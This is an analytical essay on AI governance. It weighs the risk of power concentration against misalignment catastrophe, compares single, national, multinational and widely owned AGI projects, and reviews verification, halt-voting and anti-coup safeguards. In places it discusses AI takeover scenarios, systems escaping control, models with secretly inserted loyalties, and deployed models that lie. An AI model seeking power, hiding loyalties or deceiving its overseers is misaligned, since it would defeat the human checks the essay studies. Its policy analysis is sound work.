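| 50% | 9% | 20% |
| 70% | 13% | 12% |
| 90% | 17% | 4% |

With these invented inputs, the two risks are equal when the chance of solving alignment is just under 70 per cent. Two people could therefore accept Forethought's estimate and still disagree about which danger is larger because one is more optimistic about alignment. The table leaves out small groups that seize power with AI that is only partly aligned. It also doesn't separate competition from central control, because a sole developer could lose control of its AI too.

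*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes much further than Forethought. It gives more than a 50 per cent chance that the current course leads by default to stable autocracy, and uses a simulation to argue that the time to prevent this may run out around 2027. The post is right that concentration of power remains a danger even if alignment succeeds. But the simulation depends on how quickly AI replaces workers, which nobody knows, and the post acknowledges that some of it will probably be wrong. Caplan, writing before modern AI, put the chance of a lasting world tyranny at 5 per cent. The two figures refer to different outcomes over different periods, but even allowing for that, the gap between them suggests that they rest mostly on personal judgement.

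### Is permanent oppression as bad as extinction?

Dean Ball writes in *These Parchment Barriers* that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would be worth the loss of individual autonomy in the long run. Many people would agree, but he is weighing freedom against prosperity. Choosing between freedom and survival is harder, and extinction would also end everyone's autonomy.

During the Cold War, philosophers debated whether avoiding tyranny justified risking human extinction. In 1958 Sidney Hook wrote in the American magazine *The New Leader* that the West should be prepared to risk nuclear war to avoid communist rule. Bertrand Russell, by then a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, replied that a bad government does not last for ever, whereas human extinction would. He considered Genghis Khan as bad as Stalin, but pointed out that Genghis's grandson Kublai ruled a flourishing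 civilisation in China. Russell's argument is persuasive if tyrannies end, but it is much weaker if AI can keep a regime in place after its founder's death, because oppression might then be as permanent as extinction.

The philosopher Toby Ord puts both outcomes in one category in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but can never escape a terrible condition. A dictatorship that lasted fifty years and then fell would not qualify, however many people it killed. Ord thinks these outcomes are so bad mostly because of the future they prevent. Someone who gives great weight to the billions of people who might live later will therefore tend to see extinction and permanent tyranny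 as roughly comparable, since either could destroy nearly all the value of that future.

To someone who cares mainly about people alive today, extinction looks worse than tyranny, because it would kill all of them, while under most tyrannies the majority would go on working, falling in love and raising children. Nearly everyone who lived under the dictatorships of the twentieth century evidently preferred this to being dead. Someone who cares most about preventing suffering might conclude the opposite, because extinction would end suffering and a cruel regime could prolong it for thousands of years.

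It is hard to predict how cruel a permanent tyranny would be. The governments Caplan described had to terrorise people into serving them. A ruler with robot police would not, so he might leave people alone. He might also let them starve, since he would have no use for their work, or torture them because nobody could stop him. Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently two autocrats with similar incomes can behave, even though both had to worry about revolt.

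Ord also distinguishes dystopias by who wants them. A small group can force one on everybody else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. People can choose one because they hold a mistaken ideology. Or they can be stuck in one that nobody wants, because anyone who behaves differently loses out to competitors. This last possibility is close to gradual disempowerment, and it means that lock-in can happen without a tyrant.

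Most disasters and most tyrannies, however, are neither total nor permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the population recovered after perhaps two centuries, and wages rose for many survivors. Spain and Portugal became democracies in the 1970s after decades of dictatorship. Either danger can be made to look greater by comparing its worst case with an ordinary case of the other. A permanent world dictatorship is worse than a pandemic that kills ten million people, and human extinction is worse than a decade of military rule, but neither comparison much helps a government choose between policies.

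Early action also matters more for harms that are hard to reverse, and both dangers can become irreversible well before anyone is visibly harmed. If a government takes too much control over AI, citizens can still vote it out while it depends on them, but probably not once it has automated its army. Dangerous open-weight models cannot be recalled once enough people have downloaded them, even if nobody ever uses them to cause a disaster.

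### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson questions the view that AI takeover is the worst possible outcome, a view that might lead people to accept almost any human ruler who could prevent it. He argues that people often fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are usually more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Evolution rewarded selfishness and cruelty because they often helped our ancestors survive and have children. AI developers can try to avoid rewarding these traits, and can observe an AI's behaviour much more closely than anyone can observe a politician's.

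Davidson also gives an important reason to think an AI takeover would be worse than a human coup. An AI that seized power would have shown that its training had gone badly wrong, so we should not expect it to be as kind as today's chatbots. A human coup would be weaker evidence of unusual values, because plenty of people with otherwise normal values would take absolute power if they could. The person who succeeded would probably not be typical either, since coups select for ambition and ruthlessness. Still, a human dictator would probably value some things that other people value, such as friendship or beauty, whereas an AI might use the world's resources for something no person would care about.

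Nobody can test this argument yet, and the behaviour of chatbots that have no power is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do with it. Still, it is enough to cast doubt on the assumption that a human ruler must be the safer choice. The distinction may also be hard to apply. In *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' account of extreme power concentration, mentions two complaints about the distinction. The first is that most takeovers would probably involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so observers might not know at the time who was in charge. The second is that most of the value of the future might be lost whoever was in charge.

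Some people think the future could still go well under a very small group of rulers. Hadshar discusses the possibility that a dictator would reflect on his values and come to govern better. A ruler not threatened by enemies would have time to do this, but he would decide which arguments he heard, and nobody could make him act on the good ones.

*The value of moral diversity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concentrated power would also make values less diverse among the people shaping the future. This would allow fewer moral trades, in which groups with different values each give up something they care about a little to get something they care about a lot. For instance, people who wanted to preserve wild places and people who wanted to build great cities could both get most of what they wanted by using different planets. A single ruler would have no reason to make such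 a trade. Diversity also carries risks, since people with incompatible values may fight instead of trading, and a war between two groups with advanced AI could destroy what both cared about.

### Working out a break-even point

Simple arithmetic can show how the choice between arrangements depends on how bad we think each danger is. Suppose a strong central authority over AI would leave a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. Without any coordination, the chance of catastrophe would be 15 per cent and the chance of tyranny 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and we assume for now that catastrophe and tyranny never happen together.

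If the harm of a catastrophe is 1 and the harm of a lasting tyranny is k, the expected harm is 0.05 + 0.10k under the central authority and 0.15 + 0.04k without coordination. The authority reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and increases the chance of tyranny by 6, so it is better only if k is less than 10/6, or about 1.7. Someone who thinks tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe should therefore reject the authority, and someone who thinks they are equally bad should accept it.

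The limit changes quickly if the authority is more dangerous than supporters expect:

| Chance of lasting tyranny under the authority | The authority is better if tyranny is less than |
| --- | --- |
| 6% | 5 times as bad as catastrophe |
| 10% | 1.7 times as bad |
| 14% | equally bad |
| 20% | 0.6 times as bad |

At 20 per cent, even someone who considers tyranny only three-quarters as bad as catastrophe should reject the authority. Yet nobody can estimate these chances precisely enough to tell 10 per cent from 20. In the Delphi study, the interval for power centralization alone was almost 13 points wide, and it measured only disagreement among experts. The calculation is more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for choosing a policy. If a supporter and an opponent of central authority both think tyranny and catastrophe are about equally bad, they should discuss how likely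 the authority is to become oppressive.

Uncertainty about severity is even harder to handle. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is twenty times as bad. On average, tyranny is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.45, times as bad as catastrophe. That is above the threshold of 1.7, so they should apparently reject the authority.

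But they could have counted the harm of tyranny as 1 instead. Catastrophe would then have a 90 per cent chance of being twice as bad as tyranny and a 10 per cent chance of being only one-twentieth as bad, which gives an average of about 1.8. The authority is better if catastrophe is more than 0.6 times as bad as tyranny, so now they should accept it, even though their beliefs have not changed. This is a version of the two-envelopes problem, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution. A person who is seriously unsure how bad tyranny is therefore cannot simply average the possibilities and trust the answer.

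### How each danger can cause the other

A race can also put someone in power, although the calculation treats the two dangers as separate. 80,000 Hours describes an imaginary American company, Apex AI, that automates AI research in 2029. Its rivals, including some in China, are only months behind. Fearing that China will overtake it, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the systems the council uses for analysis. When the president later tries to stop Apex from merging with a competitor, models produced for the council predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and he gives up. By 2035 the executives could seize power openly but no longer need to.

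Power becomes concentrated in this story without anyone having to defeat the army. At each step, people accept a little more concentration than they otherwise would because they fear a rival, and the company helps supply the evidence for that fear. The story is invented, and it requires both an intelligence explosion and officials who rely on a single supplier for advice. But the general pattern is believable, because governments have often accepted dependence on a few arms manufacturers during a war.

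In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes another way competition could lead to dependence. She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Auditors may need it to detect fraud, for example, and armies may come to need it against one another. Customers can currently switch suppliers because the leading companies are close in capability. If one company pulled far ahead, everyone else's security might depend on its help. Cotra adds that if the AI systems of two rival armies were badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments.

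Forethought's two largest routes fit this pattern. An autocracy that overtakes the democracies has won a race, and a democratic leader would find it easier to justify an alliance with one company if a foreign rival were close behind. The figure of 4 per cent for the chance of tyranny without coordination may therefore be much too low. If the chance were 10 per cent, as under the central authority, the authority would be better however bad tyranny was, because it would make catastrophe less likely without making tyranny more likely.

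A disaster can also help someone take power. The day after an arsonist set fire to the German parliament building in February 1933, Hitler's government issued an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press. The decree remained in force until 1945. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times. Some of that difference may arise because governments declare emergencies when democracy is already in trouble. Most democracies gave up the emergency powers they had used against Covid, but an AI disaster might seem to require permanent powers, because the knowledge that made the disaster possible would still exist.

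If half of all catastrophes left working governments behind, and one in five of those led to a lasting tyranny, the chance of tyranny would rise by 1.5 percentage points without coordination but only 0.5 under the authority. The break-even point would rise from about 1.7 to 2. The link between disaster and tyranny therefore strengthens the case for preventing disasters only modestly, unless emergencies usually end in dictatorship.

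Disasters sometimes weaken rulers instead. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote in 2006 that the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant twenty years earlier was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse. He may have exaggerated, since the country also had a failing economy and several nations that wanted independence. But the accident made it much harder for people to believe their government.

Chernobyl also shows that a ruler without competitors can still be reckless. The Soviet state owned the country's reactors, and no private company was trying to build them faster. Engineers learned in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the nuclear reaction in this type of reactor, but nobody properly warned the operators. In April 1986, at the end of a badly planned test, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserted the rods and probably helped trigger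 the explosion. Officials then waited about 36 hours before evacuating the nearest town. A free press or an independent regulator might have forced the engineers to correct the fault earlier.

A ruler who controlled the only advanced AI project might also have personal reasons to hurry. An old dictator might take large risks to get a medicine that could save his life, and a frightened one might put untested AI in charge of his guards because he no longer trusted people. Davidson and colleagues describe how competition between countries can rush military AI into use, and fear of a coup could have the same effect. If a central authority behaved like this, the estimate of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would be too low. If the chance were 15 per cent, centralised development would be no safer than uncoordinated development and would still be more likely to end in tyranny.

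## Should advanced AI be built by one project or by several?

The United States could merge its leading AI laboratories into one project, much as it gathered its atomic scientists into the Manhattan Project. American companies would then stop racing one another, but whoever ran the project would have no rival at home. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine this choice in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. They define one project as only one organisation training new frontier models from scratch, so five companies under strict government rules would still count as five projects.

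### What a merger would change

Merging American companies' AI projects into one would end the competition between them, but Davidson and Hadshar expect this to help less than it seems. Teams inside a large project can also race each other, and a government could restrain separate companies by regulating them. Rival companies also have some reasons to make AI safer. They look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may win customers with a more reliable product.

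The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool the chips that American companies now divide among competing models, which might extend the American lead. A longer lead could reduce racing, because the United States could slow down when its AI became dangerous without being overtaken. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause while they were winning.

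A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from government agencies, but foreign spies would try harder to steal from it. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's LessWrong post gave an example with invented numbers, in which spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model from a merged project. If they instead divide their effort among three companies, with a one-in-three chance against each, their chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. One reply to this kind of objection was that the government could probably protect two to five projects to a high standard. A merged project might also be much larger than the companies it replaced. If three laboratories with 100 employees each became a project with 1,000, spies would have more people to bribe.

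Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that merging would concentrate power. Merging would remove the competitors who could expose wrongdoing, as in the Project Prometheus scenario. The single project would have less reason to sell its best systems, leaving everyone else with weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the president, who has more time for one project than for five. A law could make the project sell access and accept audits, but only while the government enforced it. A company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive.

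They therefore think that merging would probably do more harm than good, though they call this a very uncertain best guess. That guess depends partly on their view that misaligned AI has less than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who accepts Christiano's much higher estimate would give more weight to anything that slowed a race. They could also be wrong if governments are bad at regulating separate companies, or if China responds less strongly than they expect. They think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

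Davidson and Hadshar point out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies could share the market and both cover their costs. In that case, developers would not have to merge, though some people think a merger is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one developer. To stop one company from pulling far ahead, Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring it to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. At the recent rate of improvement, that would limit its lead to less than a year. However, more developers would then hold powerful models, and thieves would have more places to steal them from.

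### How many projects are too many?

One commenter on LessWrong applied Bostrom's urn to AI projects. Each project that builds AGI draws a ball, and the ball may be a system that escapes control. The commenter thought destroying is easier than protecting, so a safe AI that arrived three months before a dangerous one would not help much. The best policy would then be to draw as few balls as possible. Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. Davidson agreed and added that one careful company might find a solution and share it, or prove to everyone that the usual training methods are dangerous. He expected this benefit to outweigh the added risk for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons.

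The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors. He later added that many people, including himself, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied, which suggests that customers will not force companies to be careful. One author replied, largely agreeing, but did not expect an ordinary government project to do much better. The author also said that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

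Some invented numbers show why a small number of projects might be best. Suppose that each project has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and that each rival has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a secret loyalty in the leader's systems. With one project, the risk of losing control is 5 per cent and there is no rival to examine its systems. With two, the risk that at least one loses control is about 10 per cent, and the chance of discovery is 50 per cent. With six, the risk is about 26 per cent and the chance of discovery is 97 per cent. The second project adds 50 points to the chance of discovery and about 5 to the risk, while the next four together add slightly less to the chance of discovery and more than three times as much to the risk. On these numbers, a single project would be best if outside auditors could detect secret loyalties as well as rivals could.

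Another commenter thought that merging would slow progress massively, which would be an advantage if alignment needs more time. He gave the example of fusion research, where supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for decades and left little for the alternatives. Others replied that fusion was slow mainly because it needed better magnets and computers. The Manhattan Project was just as centralised and very fast, so centralisation by itself does not seem to determine speed. Bureaucracy would also slow safety research as well as the dangerous work.

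A compromise from the same discussion would limit a single project to training basic models and testing them for catastrophic risks, while more than five companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. No American company could then race to train a larger model, and the project could not charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. But its staff would still have every new model first, and someone would have to make sure they never used one for their own ends. The hypothetical inspectorate had the same weakness, because it held the equipment it confiscated.

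### A national project and the race it might start

The best-known case for a national project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argued that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China and expected the government to take charge of the work. With a large lead, he wrote, the country could spend a few months on safety and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

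A government with a national project could stop reckless developers in its own country by absorbing them or closing them down, but it could stop foreign ones only by winning the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not attack while it was losing, and that the American government would still care about safety after it had won. Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but an American monopoly might create a dictator at home.

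Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that a rational China could not let the United States neutralise its nuclear weapons, so it would have reason to attack American data centres before an American project finished. If Chinese spies could copy the research, China might not need to attack, but the United States would not get its lead. Better secrecy would therefore give China more reason to attack.

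The same assumption makes the other dangers worse. An AI could defeat every army only if it improved so fast that no rival had time to catch up, and at that speed its developers would have little time to work out how to control it. The few people in charge of it would also have a decisive advantage over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman therefore think even a successful project could end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

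They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than hold back alone. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country believes its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so even very imperfect inspections could prevent a race.

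But these numbers are only illustrative, and others give different answers. If a country that held back alone risked being conquered, its payoff might be −20 instead of 0, and it would have to be about 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If winning alone were worth 12, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. A president who was confident of controlling the AI and avoiding a war might value winning that highly. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore most persuasive to leaders who already take the dangers seriously.

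It isn't clear that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in what Chinese officials say or do in public, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Neither government is behaving as if its survival depended on winning. They also find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over work that many officials still consider science fiction, though a visible intelligence explosion could change this. A national project intended to win a race with China might therefore cause one.

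### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects a national project partly because it would be easy to attack. Satellites could see a huge compound of chips in the desert, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. The paper expects states to deter one another instead, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to build superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could secretly disrupt its training runs, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. To keep such attacks from turning into a wider war, the paper recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

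Under this arrangement, no state has a monopoly, and no world authority is needed to prevent one. But the threat only protects governments from each other, not citizens whose own government uses AI against them. A ruler might not need superintelligence to automate the police. Terrorists have no large data centres to bomb, so Hendrycks and colleagues also propose tracking advanced chips and protecting models from theft.

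*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the threat of sabotage by rivals already deters states from seeking AI dominance. This is hard to check because a successful secret attack would look like an ordinary technical failure. The nuclear precedents for such sabotage are mixed. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm later destroyed Iranian centrifuges, which delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it.

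Better security could also make deterrence more dangerous. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and secret sabotage, and that rivals could then threaten them only with missiles. A government would have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and risking a nuclear war, possibly without knowing how advanced the project was, since satellites can detect new data centres but not better algorithms.

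### Sharing control between countries

Several writers have proposed a multinational project, such as a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, or one modelled on the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for atomic energy. In the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's analysis, one reply was that the case for combining American and Chinese work is stronger than the case for merging American companies, because no government could regulate a race between the two countries. Another was that the two countries were very unlikely to agree, and that even if they did, each might send scientists who reported everything they learned to a secret project at home.

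A multinational project could stop any reckless developer if every major power joined and no secret project survived, but nobody outside it could resist it. Its members would have to restrain it by voting, as CERN's member states do. Voting works for CERN partly because nobody can use a particle collider to rule anyone else. A member of an AI project that expected to lose an important vote might try to seize the project's computers beforehand. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would keep several laboratories inside a coordinated coalition. The laboratories could check one another's systems, though countries outside the coalition would still depend on its goodwill.

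In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom suggested relying on private ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI and encourage people all over the world to buy their shares. Governments would set safety rules, require stronger corporate governance, and promise not to confiscate the investment. He thinks this would be more practical than a Manhattan Project or a CERN for AGI, especially if AGI arrives soon, since large AI companies already exist.

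Wide ownership could make races less dangerous. A pension fund that owned shares in every leading AI company would not much care which won, and in the race model, less enmity between competitors means more safety. A foreign government would also have less reason to sabotage a company in which its own citizens had invested. But scattered shareholders rarely control a company's managers, and people too poor to buy shares would have no say. The most serious weakness is that the company's home government could break its promise to foreign shareholders, who would have only a legal claim against a government with an army.

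### Amodei's answer and the question of consent

In September 2026 a CBS interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether he would give Anthropic's technology to the government. He said he would consider only "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred some form of joint oversight by elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange, but did not commit to handing the company over. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes the exchange and points out that Amodei thinks extremely powerful AI could exist as soon as next year. If he is right about both timelines, such AI could exist before the oversight is in place.

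Under joint oversight, officials in one country could expose or block an abuse by another, a check that a national project would lack. However, several governments might be slower than one to stop a reckless company. How the democracies use their advantage also matters. In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman cite as a goal that would give China good reason to fear for its security. To people in China, a coalition in which they had no vote could look much like a single foreign government.

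Obsolete objects more fundamentally that nobody asked the public whether companies should build this technology at all. Anthropic once helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles its Claude models should follow, but it decided whether and how to use their answers. The newsletter compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who invents nuclear weapons and is merely open to governments having a say in their use.

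The objection applies equally to a national project, which would probably work in secret. The objection concerns a people's collective freedom, which good oversight after the decision to build AI cannot fully restore. The public still has some control, because legislatures could forbid the work. But AI policy has decided few elections so far, so legislators' silence is weak evidence of public consent. A vote in one country would also not be enough, because its citizens would still be affected by what other countries built.

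### What governments have chosen so far

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The Trump administration has mostly supported private companies instead. It compared its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is a shared AI platform for scientific research that uses technology from several competing companies. The White House accord of September 2026 also leaves the companies separate and relies on them to police themselves. The United States is therefore closest to the first arrangement below, but without strict rules.

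| Arrangement | Who could stop a reckless developer? | Who could stop the controller? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several companies under strict national rules | Their own government, but not a foreign one | Courts, voters and rival companies |
| One national project | The government at home, but nobody abroad without using force | Courts and voters, while the government still needs people's cooperation |
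| States that threaten sabotage | A rival state that discovers the work in time | Rival states, but not the controller's own citizens |
| One multinational project | The member governments, if nobody runs a secret project | The member governments, if enough of them agree, but nobody outside |
| Widely owned companies | The home government and, less reliably, the shareholders | Courts and shareholders, unless the home government seizes the company |
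| Companies under joint oversight by democracies | The overseeing governments, but only within their own countries | Voters and the other overseeing governments |

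## Can development be coordinated without concentrating power?

A democracy can have a powerful police force and still be free, because judges can release the people it arrests and voters can dismiss the minister in charge. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on this kind of balance, which they describe as a narrow corridor. The state must be strong enough to control violence and enforce laws, and society must be organised well enough to restrain it.

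### A strong state and a strong society

Acemoglu and Robinson describe the Tiv of Nigeria, who had no state before British rule. The Tiv used accusations of witchcraft to bring down anyone who was becoming too powerful. This prevented despotism, but the same customs restricted how people could live and trade. China is the main example of the opposite problem, a strong state with a society unable to restrain it.

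When a state gains new abilities, society also has to become better organised, or the country will drift out of the corridor. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If they are right, a government does not have to stay weak to be safe. An AI inspectorate, for example, would be less dangerous if judges, journalists and legislators gained enough expertise to check its work.

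Like Orwell's rule about weapons, the theory has the weakness of being easier to apply in hindsight, since it is easier to place a country in the corridor after seeing that it stayed free. Societies have also restrained states partly because states needed people's work, taxes and military service, and advanced AI could remove that need.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply the theory to AI and argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and control everyone, or private groups with AGI could become so capable that the state could no longer govern them. The change could begin with small decisions, such as an automated system applying a rule that would hurt someone when an official could have made an exception. Bullock and colleagues want governments to use AI with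 technical safeguards and meaningful human oversight. Forbidding officials to use it would not be safe if the companies they regulate used it freely.

An authority strong enough to coordinate development is harder to restrain internationally than within one country. No worldwide courts, unions or newspapers are strong enough to restrain a world authority, so states would have to provide most of the restraint. This is a reason to give any international body a narrow task and few powers.

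A simple contrast between state and society also leaves out companies. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among four actors: people, the state, enterprises and some AI systems. It counts AI as an actor because AI systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement, and it does not claim that AI is conscious. This approach could help regulators notice when a company is gaining power over both citizens and government. But treating an AI system as a separate actor might help its owner avoid blame for what the system does.

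The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new methods of group decision-making, also considers the loss of useful technology. It describes a trilemma in which people assume that they have to give up progress, safety or participation. If they give up safety, companies race ahead and the public takes part mainly as customers and investors, which is close to uncoordinated development. If they give up participation, a few trusted bodies control the technology, which is close to concentrated power. If they give up progress, they may keep control and avoid some risks but go without new medicines and sources of energy.

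The organisation thinks better institutions could provide all three. It recommends citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot, and tools such as Pol.is, which civic technologists in Taiwan used to find proposals that people with different views could support. It also wants companies that limit their investors' returns. The assemblies and tools could show what the public wants, but they do not force a company or an army to comply. Nor did Anthropic's public consultation on its models' principles, which the organisation helped to run, force the company to adopt the results.

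### Checking computers without reading them

Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors copy their most valuable AI models, but an agreement to limit training may not require this. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that AI chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model they are training, which is a short code computed from the model's parameters. Any change to the parameters changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it.

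The developer also keeps a record of the whole training run. An inspector picks parts of the run at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats them. If the results match the fingerprints, the record is probably accurate. The inspector can then use it to check how much computation the developer used and whether the training broke any agreed rule. The model can stay at the developer's site throughout.

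Inspectors can monitor a very large site by checking a small random sample of its chips. Suppose a developer uses 1 per cent of its chips for a forbidden training run. If an inspector examines 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one of them was used in the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The chance is about the same whether the site has 50,000 chips or a million. If the developer uses only 0.1 per cent of its chips, the inspector has to examine about 3,000 for the same chance, but the forbidden run will also take much longer.

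Inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about, so Shavit would also track chips from the factory. This is possible because so few companies can make them, though smugglers could still divert some. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some use security features inside the chips or separate monitoring devices, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six. But parts of the technology do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and Baker and colleagues warn that the system would need safeguards against abuse.

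Verification would mainly reduce races between countries, since a government can hold back more safely if it would probably notice a rival failing to do the same. It would protect citizens less, because a government could obey every limit on training and still use permitted models to watch its people. Inspectors would also have trouble detecting better algorithms, which could let a developer train a forbidden model on a small number of hidden chips.

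### Who could order a halt?

An agreement also needs a body with the authority to stop a dangerous project. This authority can be much narrower than the inspectorate's, because a body that can only switch computers off does not have to own any or know how to use them. But it could still abuse its authority by stopping every developer except its favourite.

Dividing the authority helps, but the number of votes required makes a large difference. Suppose five bodies vote on whether to halt a project. Each independently has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an unjustified halt and a 10 per cent chance of opposing a justified one.

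| Votes needed for a halt | Chance of an unjustified halt | Chance of blocking a justified halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule therefore avoids most of the trouble a veto causes, but this depends on the five bodies judging independently. If one government appointed all five, or all five took advice from the same AI system, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and both figures for the majority rule could be close to 10 per cent.

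Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a different rule in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Large AI computers would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, signed a permit every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's computers and spare another's. He imagined using the rule to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time.

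Any of the three could stop everything by refusing to sign. If each had the same 10 per cent chance of error, they would have about a 27 per cent chance of causing an unjustified halt and a 0.1 per cent chance of missing a justified one. Buterin's rule is therefore better at stopping a disaster than at keeping useful work going. A halt would also favour anyone with enough hidden or older chips to carry on. Armies would probably demand an exemption, and if they got one, a halt could leave military AI without civilian competitors.

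### Checks inside AI projects

A treaty between countries would do little to stop the head of an AI company from plotting to seize power at home. Davidson and colleagues recommend several safeguards, beginning with audits to check whether a model is secretly loyal to someone. Auditors would examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Different teams would control different stages of development, so nobody could tamper with all of them, and several people would review each piece of code.

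Developers would also take a fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places, to reveal any later change. A fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that someone inserted during training, because the altered model would be the one the developers recorded. Auditors therefore need access during training.

Developers can also train models to refuse to help with a coup. But researchers often retrain models, which can remove the refusal. Davidson and colleagues would therefore restrict access to models that would help, including for senior executives, and require several people to approve their use. They would also have AI systems alert independent people if someone asked for help with a coup.

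Deciding what the models should refuse is harder. A rule to obey the law would stop a general from sending robots to arrest the legislature, but might not stop an elected leader who first changed the law. Hitler's emergency decree of 1933, for example, had legal form. A model that judged for itself whether a government was legitimate could judge wrongly, and would give its developer power over elected officials. Such cases need courts and legislatures as well as rules for AI.

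For armies, Davidson and colleagues suggest buying autonomous weapons from several suppliers and giving different officers command of different groups. They tentatively suggest banning the weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and adding a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's training. The suppliers would have to use different AI models as well as different factories, since a secret loyalty in a shared model could spread to every robot.

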